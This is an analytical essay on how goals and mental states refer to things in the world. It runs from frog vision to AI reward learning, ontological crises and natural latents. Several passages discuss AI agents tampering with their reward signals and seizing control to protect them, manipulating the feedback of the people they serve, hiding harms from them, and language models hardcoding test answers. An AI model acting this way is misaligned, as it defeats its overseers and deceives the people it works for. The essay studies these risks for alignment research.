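The state might represent the fly or the spot on the retina. Even if it represents something outside the frog, that could be a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving object. For most of frogs' history, these have generally been the same thing. Frogs will also snap at air-gun pellets, but it seems wrong to say that the state represents pellets.

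Teleological theories explain why a frog that snaps at a pellet is making a mistake. According to PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content*, these theories derive the content of a mental state from the biological functions of the mechanisms that produce and use it. A heart makes a noise as well as pumping blood, but pumping is its function because pumping kept the animal's ancestors alive. The frog's visual system exists because it helped earlier frogs catch food, so it misfires when it responds to a pellet. The main objection is that biological functions are too indefinite to determine whether the frog's visual state represents a fly, food, a small dark object or the spot on the retina.

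In 1986 Fred Dretske tried to solve the distality problem by appealing to creatures that can detect the same thing in more than one way. A dog owner may know that the dog is at home from its bark, the click of its claws or the lead hanging on its hook. These sensory signals have nothing in common, so the dog is a better candidate for what the owner's state represents than any one of them. A critic can say that the state represents "a bark or a click or the sight of a lead". Dretske replied that a creature that learns can always add new signs, so no fixed list of signals will match what its state responds to. This argument works quite well for dog owners but not for a frog that has only one way of detecting flies. A critic can also redefine the list as whatever signs the owner has learned so far.

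Ruth Millikan (1984) explained what the frog's internal state represents by looking at the parts of the frog that use it. The tongue and stomach helped earlier frogs only when there was food in front of them, so the state represents food rather than a dark spot on the retina. But snapping also helped only if the fly was not poisonous and no snake was waiting nearby, and it is hard to say why the state does not represent these conditions too. Millikan's answer also implies that the frog is concerned with nutrition, which it cannot detect, since it snaps at pellets just as eagerly.

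Karen Neander looked instead at the mechanism that produces the state. A frog's eyes and brain can respond to a small, dark, moving thing, so on Neander's account the state represents that thing. It doesn't represent the spot on the retina, because the system responds to the spot as a means of responding to the thing outside. One critic's counterexample is a population of toads that eat certain insects only when they are red, because the red ones contain potassium that the toads need. By Neander's reasoning, the toads respond to redness as a means of responding to potassium, so their visual system would represent potassium-rich food. Neander must either amend the theory or accept that an animal's visual system can represent something hidden inside an insect.

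Peter Schulte added a requirement about what psychologists call constancy. The light reaching the eye from a white shirt is very different in sunshine and in shade, but the shirt looks white in both because the brain corrects for the lighting. A state that stays the same while the signals at the eye change seems to be about the shirt and not the signals. One objection is that Schulte narrows Dretske's idea without justifying the change. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve the frog problem, reports a consensus that none is convincing, and argues that even the two best, Millikan's and one by Martínez, fall short.

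This is a serious gap in the theory of representation, but the frog is an unusually hard case because it does so little with its information. Abel and Ho distinguish goals from reflexes and habits by how they combine with new knowledge. In a standard experiment, a researcher moves the water in a maze. If the rat needs very little training to stop running to the old place, it is probably pursuing a goal. Human behaviour provides much richer evidence. Someone who wants an apricot will put down a plastic one after learning that it is plastic, even though it looks the same as before, and will look behind a screen if told that the real apricot is there. The frog goes on snapping at pellets, so its behaviour can't be used to separate the candidates in this way.

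Biological function may also be the wrong guide to what people want. On a simple teleological theory, someone who puts sweetener in their coffee really wants the energy that sugar gave their ancestors, and has made a mistake. A supporter of the theory can reply that people acquire new functions by learning, so a person's own history matters more than their ancestors'. But then the distality problem returns, because a person learns from signals at the senses.

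### Message and referent

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne conclude that this problem has no solution for an agent that learns about its goal from its observations. Such an agent can never distinguish a message about its goal from the thing in the world that the message refers to, they argue. If people send it a large reward because they are pleased with something it has done, it may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and "no observation can refute that".

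Cohen explains the argument in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. The agent then has two hypotheses about where reward comes from. On the distal hypothesis, reward is the number on the box, while on the proximal one it is the number that the camera sees. To find out which is right, the agent can put a card with a 1 on it between the camera and the box:

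| | Ordinary day | Card in front of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Number on the box | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Number the camera sees | 0.4 | 1 |
| Reward the agent receives | 0.4 | 1 |

A rational learner updates its beliefs by multiplying odds:

odds of camera against box, afterwards = odds before × P(reward | camera) / P(reward | box)

On an ordinary day both hypotheses predict 0.4, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, however many such days there are. With the card in place, the box hypothesis still predicts 0.4 but the agent gets 1, so it gives up that hypothesis at once. The agent can refute the camera hypothesis in the same way only by interfering with something even closer to itself, such as the wire from the camera, and then the hypothesis that survives is about the wire.

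To teach the agent that the card doesn't count, people might cover the box themselves and press a button to mark that day's reward as void. Cohen points out that the proximal hypothesis needs only a small amendment to fit this lesson, since reward could be what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. After enough such lessons, the amended hypothesis might become so complicated that the agent would ignore it, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether that could work.

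In the interview, Cohen sets out six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands the value of finding things out.
3. It does not start out regarding the distal hypothesis as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments cost it little.
5. It has enough possible actions that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward.
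6. It can beat less capable opponents, such as people who want to stop it, at any game that it is possible to win.

The last two concern the agent's power. They determine how dangerous it would be, and Cohen thinks it would try to take over the world to protect its reward, but they don't affect what its goal refers to.

Cohen names exceptions to the second, third and fourth assumptions. The second, that an agent will experiment rationally, fails for a pessimistic agent Cohen designed, which judges every plan by the worst result that any reasonably plausible hypothesis predicts and so avoids doing anything new. A chess program would probably violate the third, because "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on planet Earth that records wins, and the program could hardly test the longer theory by moving pawns. The fourth can fail for a short-sighted agent,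 because experiments take up a large part of the time it cares about.

An example shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose that ordinary work keeps the box at 0.6, and that a day spent putting up the card lets it slip to 0.5. If the proximal hypothesis is right, the agent gains 0.4 on that day and on every later day that it leaves the card in place. If the distal one is right, it loses 0.1 and goes back to work. With N days ahead of it and a probability p for the proximal hypothesis:

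expected gain from the experiment = p × 0.4 × N − (1 − p) × 0.1

This is positive when N is greater than (1 − p)/(4p). An agent that gives the proximal hypothesis a 10% chance should do the experiment if it has at least three days left, but an agent that gives it a one-in-a-million chance would need almost 700 years.

All of this treats reward as the agent's goal, which the first assumption does not establish. An agent can learn exactly what causes its reward without adopting reward as its goal. One critic gives the example of a monk who works out that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation, but declines it because it would also change what he cares about. Cohen replies that an agent's deeper reasons do not matter if it is in fact pursuing reward, just as one can predict what would happen if Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House without knowing his reasons. But the monk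 is not pursuing reward at all. Another commenter mentions video-game players who want a high score, but not by cheating. They treat the score as evidence of how well they are playing, and it stops being evidence once they tamper with it.

The claim that no observation can refute the proximal hypothesis also depends on what the agent counts as evidence. If people rush in and tear down the card, that strongly suggests that sending the reward was not what pleased them. An agent that wanted to know what they meant could learn a lot from this, while one that counted only the reward as information about its goal would learn only that people get in the way. A child learning a word from her parents is more like the first agent. When they point at a dog and say "dog", she could take the word to mean the sight of a dog, but she can also see them call the dog when it is out of sight.

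### What reward does to a learner

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner put forward a more radical reply, that reward shapes an agent without generally becoming its goal. Turner was writing about a family of learning methods called policy gradients, in which a program adjusts the numbers, θ, that determine how likely it is to take each action. In the simplest version:

change in θ = step size × reward × (direction in θ that makes the action just taken more likely)

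Reward is a multiplier in this formula. It makes the agent more likely to repeat what it has just done, and the agent doesn't need to predict reward or even have the concept of it.

Turner imagines someone going out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward signal in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led the person to the pizza, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". Thoughts about reward grow stronger only if the person was having them. Similarly, a robot that gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin will come to notice rubbish and pick it up. It may later discover the button that delivers the reward. If it cares about clearing up rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button, because it can foresee that doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor.

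Selection for reward does not guarantee a desire for reward either. Turner's example is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants without making that their aim. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and crude, and could not prepare people for sperm banks. According to Cohen, a learning program with a good model of the world can practise on imagined situations, including ones where its old habits no longer earn reward, and so lose those habits much faster. Cohen also doubts that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it.

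Part of the disagreement between Cohen and Turner is about words. Cohen describes a chess program as believing that reward comes from winning, where others would say it wants to win, and he accepts that these mean the same thing. They also disagree about how often learning will produce such an agent. Cohen thinks it takes an enormous bias in favour of the distal hypothesis, whereas Turner expects agents to care about ordinary things first, because those are what they were dealing with when they were rewarded. Turner accepts that AIXI, which plans explicitly for reward, would take control of the reward signal.

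Language models trained by 2025 fit Turner's account better than Cohen's, though not decisively. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cut corners, and a model may write a test's expected answers into its code instead of writing a program that computes them. In a later essay, Turner classes this as completing the task in an unintended way, not as seeking a higher reward for its own sake. The evidence is ambiguous because a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may only mean that it wants to do well. Turner now thinks it more likely that a model could come to seek reward, since language models have already read about reward when training with rewards begins.

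### Caring about particular people

People are the best evidence that a learner can come to care about something beyond its teaching signals. A baby has only signals to learn from, such as warmth, milk, a voice and a smell. Because these arrive together, the simplest explanation is that one person causes them all and still exists when she leaves the room. Once the baby's world model includes its mother, rewards can strengthen thoughts about her. Years later, the child may read that reward signals in the brain taught people to love their mothers. No observation could refute the suggestion that the child really loves the signal, but the child does not need to refute it, because few people decide whom they love by testing hypotheses about where their reward comes from.

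Love for one person also goes beyond what the signals could specify. If a perfect double secretly replaced a woman's husband, her senses and reward signals would be the same as before. Yet if she found out, she would want to know where her husband was. As with the two mothers and their sons, her history makes her desire about one individual, the man she met and married.

The human evidence has limits, because some people do adopt the signal as a goal, as addicts may, and Turner thinks that most people care about pleasure to some extent. Most people would choose the enjoyment of a pizza without the pizza over a pizza they wouldn't enjoy, unless they were very hungry. Cohen's argument has more force when people use their feelings to find out what they want, as when a student tries several subjects before choosing a degree. But a student who enjoys chemistry usually takes the enjoyment as a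 sign that the subject suits them. If a pill made every lecture enjoyable, the enjoyment would no longer show which subject suited the student, and a student who knew about the pill would discount it.

Abram Demski, another AI researcher, agrees with Turner that learners are not reward-seekers by definition, but he worries that if an agent learning from signals comes to care about the process that delivers its reward, no lesson can correct it, because an accurate picture of that process will predict the rewards at least as well as any other. Turner replies that the lessons strengthen behaviour and do not test predictions, and that an agent whose values form early can protect them. Demski doubts that the order of lessons matters that much in artificial neural networks. It plainly matters somewhat for people, which is why parents try to keep addictive drugs away from their children until they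 are old enough to understand addiction.

### Demski's easy and hard problems

Demski also separates an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. The easy problem arises when a designer can write down the utility function and put it in a module that scores what happens. An agent that tries to get high scores from the module has a reason to tamper with it. Dewey's remedy is to have the agent judge possible futures by its present utility function. Demski compares the difference between these agents to the difference between mentioning a word and using it, since the first maximises "whatever the module says" and the second maximises what the module currently measures. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the easy problem is tampering with the reward function, and the hard problem is tampering with the feedback from which an agent learns that function.

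The hard problem arises when nobody can write the function down. Suppose a daughter wants to arrange whatever housing her elderly father wants. She thinks there is a 70% chance that he wants to stay in his house and a 30% chance that he wants to move to a flat nearby. She can certainly get him the flat, but has only an even chance of making the house safe enough. She can ask him plainly, and he will answer truthfully. She can ask a leading question that will make him say "the flat" whatever he thinks, or she can spend months persuading him until he really does prefer it. Her chance of success depends on what she is trying to match:

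| What she tries to match | Ask plainly | Ask a leading question | Persuade him |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he says | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |
| What he will want by then | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1 |
| What he wants now | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

If she asks plainly, her chance is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65 in every row. The 0.35 is her chance (0.7 × 0.5) when she learns nothing about his wishes and guesses that he would rather stay.

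Judging every future by her current goal solves the easy problem, but it does not help her if that goal is to match what her father says. She would still prefer to ask the leading question, because he really would say "the flat". She would be tampering with her father while leaving her own standards unchanged. A goal about his wishes has to refer to the wishes themselves, even though she can learn about them only through signals such as his words.

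Matching what he wants now is much better, but it requires her to know how his words relate to his wishes. To avoid being a burden, he may say he would like the flat. An agent that learned only from his answers could not distinguish this from a real preference, just as Cohen's agent could not tell the box from the camera on an ordinary day. The daughter has more evidence, such as how he looked when he said it and what he did when his own father was old.

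*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a kind of learner that fits her situation. It never perceives its reward directly, but it can estimate the reward at any moment by an experiment, which may be costly. The father's answer is then only a measurement of what she cares about. The definition does not require reward to be an observation, but someone still has to specify which experiments measure the father's wishes and which change them.

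Demski describes a stranger case, in which an AI is supposed to do whatever an ideal human society would decide after long reflection. The AI cannot simulate such a society, so it has to reason about what the society would choose. If it concludes that the society would build a copy of it, and that the copy could take control of the decision, it has an incentive to reason towards a goal that is easy to achieve. Demski suggests that such an agent should ignore any influence its actions have on its estimate of its own utility function, but thinks this is probably too simple. A daughter who disregarded all her influence over her father's wishes would gain nothing by wearing him down, but she would also see no point in showing him round the flat so that he could make up his mind.

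## What a goal refers to when the world model is wrong

Suppose the daughter learns that her elderly father wants to stay in his house because he believes his late wife's ghost lives there and would be lonely without him. She doesn't believe in ghosts. She could arrange convincing signs that the ghost had moved happily to the new flat, which would satisfy her father but deceive him. Yet if there is no ghost, it is hard to see what would fulfil his wish.

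The father seems to have an external goal, since he would turn down a pill that made him believe his late wife's ghost had company while she sat alone. But the ghost he wants to help exists only in his model of the world. A causal theory of reference can explain how he thinks about his wife as she was, but not how he thinks about her ghost, since no ghost caused those thoughts.

### Utility as a function of latent variables

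*The Pointers Problem*, by the AI researcher John Wentworth (2020), illustrates the difficulty with a simplified person who has a world model and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. A few variables in the model are observations, such as the light reaching the person's eyes. Most are latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people, which the person has to infer. Observations do not fully determine the latent variables, so even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

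The person's utility function, u, depends mostly on latent variables. For example, people want their friends to be happy, but what looks like a smile is only evidence of happiness and could be a grimace. The person can calculate only the expected value of u, but wants u itself to be high and would object to a trick that raised only the estimate.

The latent variables belong to the model, so Wentworth calls it "a type error" to talk about whether someone's values are actually satisfied. Programmers use this term for giving a function the wrong kind of input. A utility function that takes the mood of each ghost as input cannot score a world without ghosts. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in someone's model, and what it means for them to correspond.

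There are three reasons a person might never learn the value of a latent variable. First, they may never estimate it, because people work out only the parts of their model that they need. Someone can value the happiness of people they have never thought about, since to make a choice they need to know only how their actions would change things. Second, the evidence available to them may not settle it. They may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life, and never find out. Third, the variable may match nothing in the world, like the ghost or a perpetual motion machine.

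The first two are not objections to external goals. The dying woman's wish for the library to survive is external because it depends on a fact she will never learn. Only the third casts doubt on whether the goal refers to anything.

### Killings that stay out of the news

Wentworth uses an example to show that people value things they would not detect. An AI tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world about as highly as a similar one without a genocide. The person ranks another world low because its pictures include a news broadcast about mass graves. The AI may conclude that the person prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

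If the AI acted on this conclusion, it would suppress the reports and the person's rankings would improve. Someone who cared only about not being upset would not object. But most people would surely be horrified to find out, and would object more to the killings than to the censorship. The AI treated their rankings as what they valued, when the rankings were only evidence of it.

Asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions avoids the problem with the pictures, but it requires them to foresee what the actions would do. Their model of the world may be inaccurate, or may not include the action at all. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which might not have fitted into any premodern person's view of the world.

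People's choices also don't reveal everything they care about. A woman in Lisbon may care about a stranger in Osaka, but her choices can't show this if nothing she does will ever affect the stranger's life.

### Learning that there are no ghosts

Demski (2021) thought that Wentworth's ghost example confused people because its simplest version is not obviously a problem. If there are no ghosts, no ghosts are unhappy, and someone who wanted them to be happy can stop worrying. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* therefore makes the example harder in stages.

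Suppose a woman and almost everyone she knows try to please the ghosts of their ancestors. When she explains why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives, she appeals to what the ancestors want. Then she learns that there are no ghosts. Even this may not be a deep problem, because her preferences may already cover the possibility, just as someone planning a picnic may already know what they want to do if it rains. A helper who understood her well enough could then predict how her wishes would change.

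In Demski's last version, she does not trust the change. She knows she would eventually find something to believe and something to do with herself, but she has no confidence that her reactions would be good. She would want to think carefully about how to reason in a world without ghosts before anyone treated her first reaction as her true values.

She might react in at least three ways. First, she could give up the explanations but keep the values, and go on thinking that lying is wrong. That would suggest honesty mattered to her for its own sake, even if she had sincerely said she was honest for the ancestors. People in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments were often just as wrong about why they chose something.

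Or she could drop every value she had explained in terms of ghosts. She would still enjoy physical pleasure, beauty and dancing (except at ceremonies), but would no longer care much about truth, family or hard work. In that case, honesty was probably only a means of pleasing the ancestors, just as walking to Main Street is only a means of getting an espresso.

She could also be selective, asking which values she would have held anyway and which her belief in ghosts had distorted. She might stay loyal to her living relatives, for example, but stop refusing to speak to a cousin who had insulted a shrine. If she has to work this out, she may never have settled what she valued for its own sake, and may be partly deciding now.

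These reactions are imperfect evidence of what she wanted before, because such a shock could change what she wants as well as reveal it. But we would not expect any of them from someone who had wanted only the comfort of believing the ancestors were pleased. Such a person would want the belief back, and should welcome a pill that restored it.

### When the thing comes apart

A variable can also match something in the world imperfectly. Demski's example is depression, which people talk about as if it were a single hidden condition. Many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. The single condition may still be worth including in a model because it makes the model simpler and quicker to use. But someone who takes it literally believes in a further fact that could in principle vary even if all the other variables stayed the same, and they may care about that fact.

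Suppose people wanted to get rid of depression but could not understand the more detailed account, which divides it into several separate problems. A helper who thought only in terms of those problems might have no concept of depression. The helper shouldn't just convince people that depression has been cured, and adopting their cruder model would make the treatment worse.

Demski's solution relies on people being able to recognise when someone else understands a thing better than they do. You might trust a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression over yourself to judge how depressed someone was. You would be trusting the psychiatrist's estimates to follow the truth rather than your opinion, since a helper could make your opinion match its estimates by fooling you. There may be no objective fact about which model of depression is best, so the people who want help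 have to say what counts as a better one.

### A robot that shoots at blue

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a machine that rolls forward, sweeps a camera around and fires a laser at anything that looks blue enough in the image. An observer would say that its goal is to rid the world of blue objects. But it also fires uselessly at a blue hologram while ignoring the grey projector that produces it. If somebody fits a lens that makes yellow things look blue, the robot doesn't resist and starts shooting yellow things. Alexander concludes that the robot has no goal and only carries out its program, though its builders may have had the goal of destroying blue objects.

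In a comment, Wei Dai replaced it with a robot that does plan. This robot models the world as a flat grid of cells, each with its own intrinsic colour. It predicts that shooting a blue cell will turn the cell another colour, and its utility falls as the number of blue cells rises. The real world is not made of such cells, so Dai asked what the robot "actually wants".

One reader answered that the robot wants to avoid *seeing* blue and would do best to destroy its camera. This is the internal view again, and it doesn't follow from Dai's description. The utility function counts blue cells, not blue images, so the robot has no reason to tamper with its sensor, just as the robot that values stamps has none.

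Another reader suggested that the robot wants whatever action would leave the fewest blue cells according to its current model, and that this probably matches no coherent goal about the real world. A third said such an agent could be described as "optimizing a world that is not ours". Both answers seem right, because the robot's design doesn't specify what it should do about light and surfaces.

Another reader asked why anyone should care, since the robot doesn't. People can ask themselves what they want when their picture of the world changes. This reader would admit to having only guesses and leave the question to a wiser version of themselves. The woman who stops believing in ghosts is in the same position. Unlike the robot, which will keep shooting, she can at least recognise that her old goal needs interpreting.

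### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc, who had defended the possibility of external goals two years earlier, gave this difficulty its usual name, an ontological crisis, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology here is the set of things and states that a model contains. An agent has an ontological crisis when it adopts a new model in which its old goal no longer has a clear meaning. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might want to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms.

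De Blanc's method is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one, and then use the old utility function:

utility of a new state = sum over old states of φ(old state, given the new state) × utility of the old state

Here φ is the translation, which consists of probabilities because a new state may correspond partly to several old ones. To find it, a program searches for translations in both directions that make the two models match as closely as possible. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give the new model's prediction. The two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc scores the mismatches with D, the same measure that active inference uses for risk.

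In the worked example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best translation from ten runs of de Blanc's program was approximately the one in the second row of this table. The third row gives the utilities that follow for de Blanc's agent, and the last gives those for an agent that had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left:

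| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell it translates to | 1 | 2 | half 2, half 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if it wanted the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if it wanted the second cell | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The first agent goes to the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc mentions a less plausible alternative, which is to go to the cell one step short of the end. In the old model, the right-hand end was also the cell three steps from the left, so nothing distinguished wanting to be at the end from wanting to be three steps along. In the new model these are different cells, because the corridor is longer than the agent thought. The translation maps the old end to the new one largely because the agent can see when it is at the end.

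Part of the second agent's goal no longer refers to anything definite. The agent can know that it is standing in the middle cell, but there is no further fact about whether that cell is the old second cell or the old third, so the 0.5 does not represent uncertainty about where the agent is.

The translation also loses information. A step to the right from the middle of the new corridor always leads to the fourth cell. But if the agent translates the middle cell into the old model, takes the step in that model and translates the result back, then by de Blanc's figures it has only a 36% chance of being in the fourth cell, a 50% chance of being at the right-hand end, and a 14% chance of still being in the middle.

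De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too long for large ones, and assumes the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same. It also preserves whatever is useful for prediction, which may not be what the agent cares about. If two kinds of creature behave identically but only one can suffer, a translation based on prediction need not distinguish them.

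Hibbard suggests that the designer instead describe the kinds of object that matter and have the agent look for them in whatever model it learns. That helps if the new model contains something that fits the description. But an agent looking for the father's ghost would find nothing, and the designer would still have to decide what the agent should do then.

### Ontological crises in people

Wei Dai (2012) later asked, in *Ontological crisis in humans*, whether people face the same problem. Dai's example is a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house, using a model made up of everyday objects. A prankster replaces that model with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function needs a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so it crashes when it doesn't get one.

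Dai thinks that people's everyday models divide the world into the self, other people and "dumb matter", and that their values depend on this division. Pain, for instance, seems to be a quantity attached to a person, but physics contains no such quantity. To confront the crisis fully, people would have to restate their values in terms of physics. Instead, they keep the everyday model and use physics only for particular calculations, so they never have to decide which movements of particles count as pain. Dai considers this clever but doubts that it could work in a future where people have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds.

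One reader saw no crisis because learning that apples are made of atoms hadn't made them harder to eat. When another reader asked for real problems in applying morality today, Dai gave as examples the questions of when a fetus can feel pain that matters morally and which animals can.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* defends the apple-eater's attitude. It imagines people who value warmth in the world, not just the feeling of it, and who then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because the universe contains no basic substance called heat, or they could conclude that valuable things can consist of parts and that the warm water in front of them has what they valued. Arbital recommends the second response as a default, but concedes that an agent could consistently adopt either. The case is harder if people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers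 and of fireplaces as a single thing, because they would then have to decide whether to keep valuing both.

Dai is less confident that everything can be rescued. Evolution put human world models together piecemeal, so there may be no principled way to translate all our values, and Dai thinks nihilism deserves more attention as a possible answer. One commenter described two weeks of depression after concluding that the universe had no meaning. The commenter then decided that they cared about things because of their own makeup, and found this good enough.

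LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example of such a crisis. Dai considers it mild at most, because a world of gods, self, other people and matter isn't very different from the same world without gods. But as one reader observed, someone may put pleasing God above everything else, and in practice such a person would hardly ever weigh their other concerns for their own sake. If they lose their faith, this small change in their model of the world has a large effect on their life, because those neglected concerns suddenly decide everything they do.

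Another reader distinguished finding out that something isn't fundamental from finding out that it isn't real. Heat, apples and libraries are real but not fundamental, so goals about them still refer to something after we discover what they consist of. Ghosts are not real, so physics cannot discover what they consist of.

### Variables that two minds must share

A general solution to the pointers problem, if one exists, should explain why some concepts survive a change of model. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine stressed that two models can make the same predictions with completely different internal structures. Yet children learn new words from a few examples, which suggests that people already agree on most of the things a word could plausibly mean. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which such agreement must hold.

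Alice and Bob have different models but predict the same probabilities for two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call these observables, although nobody has to measure them in full. Alice wants to be sure that Bob could work out the value of her latent variable from his own, whatever his happens to be. Each of their latent variables must satisfy the first of these conditions:

1. Mediation: the latent variable screens off X₁ from X₂, so it explains everything the two parts have in common.
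2. Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent variable, and so is X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is an approximate example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, you can estimate the temperature very precisely from either of two regions that are some distance apart. Once you know the temperature, observing the molecules in one region provides almost no further information about those in the other. So if Bob's model explains why the two regions are correlated, he must have some way to work out the temperature, even if he has no word for it.

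Bob's variable mediates between X₁ and X₂, so whatever they have in common must pass through it. This includes Alice's variable, which can be read off either part, so Bob's variable must determine hers. Conversely, only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee, because her variable must be recoverable from each part alone. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known, or he could use X₂ for the same reason, and the guarantee has to cover both choices.

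Approximate versions of the conditions give approximate guarantees. In another example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The two batches nearly always agree. Given the second batch, her average remaining uncertainty about the first result is 0.058 bits, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit. The flips are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly, and the theorem gives:

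uncertainty about the result, given the bias ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

This is a good reason to think that some of the concepts in people's goals are not just private inventions. A person who valued warmth in the world could explain the goal to someone with a very different theory of physics. The method might also work for the dying woman's library. In ten years, either the building or the villagers' borrowing records might show whether the library is open, and it doesn't matter that she will see neither. But mediation could fail. The same money might keep the roof sound and the shelves full, and then the building and the records would be connected by more than whether the library is open.

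Natural latents do not always exist. According to a reviewer of an earlier post, *Natural latents*, it is an open question which environments and agents produce many of them. Sam Eisenstat's rival theory, condensation, has much the same aim. According to *Condensation and relevance*, it also tries to show that, under further assumptions, agents who agree on some observable facts, such as the readings of scientific instruments, will share many abstract concepts.

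More importantly, a variable can correspond to something other than what the person values. Suppose the father believes that the ghost is restless on some nights, and that he can tell equally well from creaking upstairs or a draught in the hall. His daughter thinks the wind causes both. If "the ghost is restless tonight" is a natural latent over the creaks and draughts, she must be able to work it out from something in her own model, and she can, because those are the windy nights. But nobody would say that he had wanted to keep the wind company. He wants to stay because he thinks the ghost has feelings, a belief that adds nothing to his predictions about creaks and draughts.

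### Does the internal view return?

The father uses his model to describe what he wants, but what he wants is not a fact about the model. If it were, he could get it by having someone edit the model. Wentworth's statement that values depend on latent variables in a person's own model sounds rather like the claim that people care only about what is in their heads. The word "input" is ambiguous here in the same way as in the argument de Blanc attacked in 2009.

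One reader who discussed Dai's robot made a better case for internal goals. The reader suggested that pleasure and pain seem to drive people, and that no improvement in someone's picture of the world could show that these feelings don't exist. De Blanc likewise accepts that an agent can avoid ontological crises by caring only about its sensory inputs, because the set of possible inputs doesn't change when the model does. AIXI does this, and de Blanc thinks people and other animals partly rely on something similar. So one kind of internal goal is sure to have a definite object.

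But this is an advantage of having such goals, not evidence that people have no others. A man who wanted only to own the coat he was already wearing would never be disappointed, but we could not infer from this what most people want. Few of people's internal goals concern raw sensory signals. Someone who wants to stop being depressed has an internal goal, and depression was Demski's example of something that may turn out not to be one thing under a better theory. Dai's examples included pain and the self. Wanting to be happy relies on a model of one's own mind, and that model can be wrong about what there is to want. If the possibility of such an error meant that nobody can really want a library to survive, it would also mean that nobody can really want to be happy.

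The father's case shows that a person can have an external goal whose object does not exist. His wish is sincere and is not about his own feelings, but if there are no ghosts, nothing can fulfil it. The daughter can still tell him what she believes and ask whether he would want to stay if she were right. He may find that he also wants to stay near something real, the garden his wife planted.

The parent who saves for children they will never see grown up is in a better position, because the children exist. It may be less certain what "prosperous" refers to. If the parent thinks of prosperity as owning a farm, and in sixty years almost nobody owns farms, there may be no fact about whether the children's lives are what the parent had in mind, as with the middle cell of de Blanc's longer corridor. The parent can prepare for this as Demski suggests, by leaving the trust to someone whose judgement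 of a good life they would rely on over their own.
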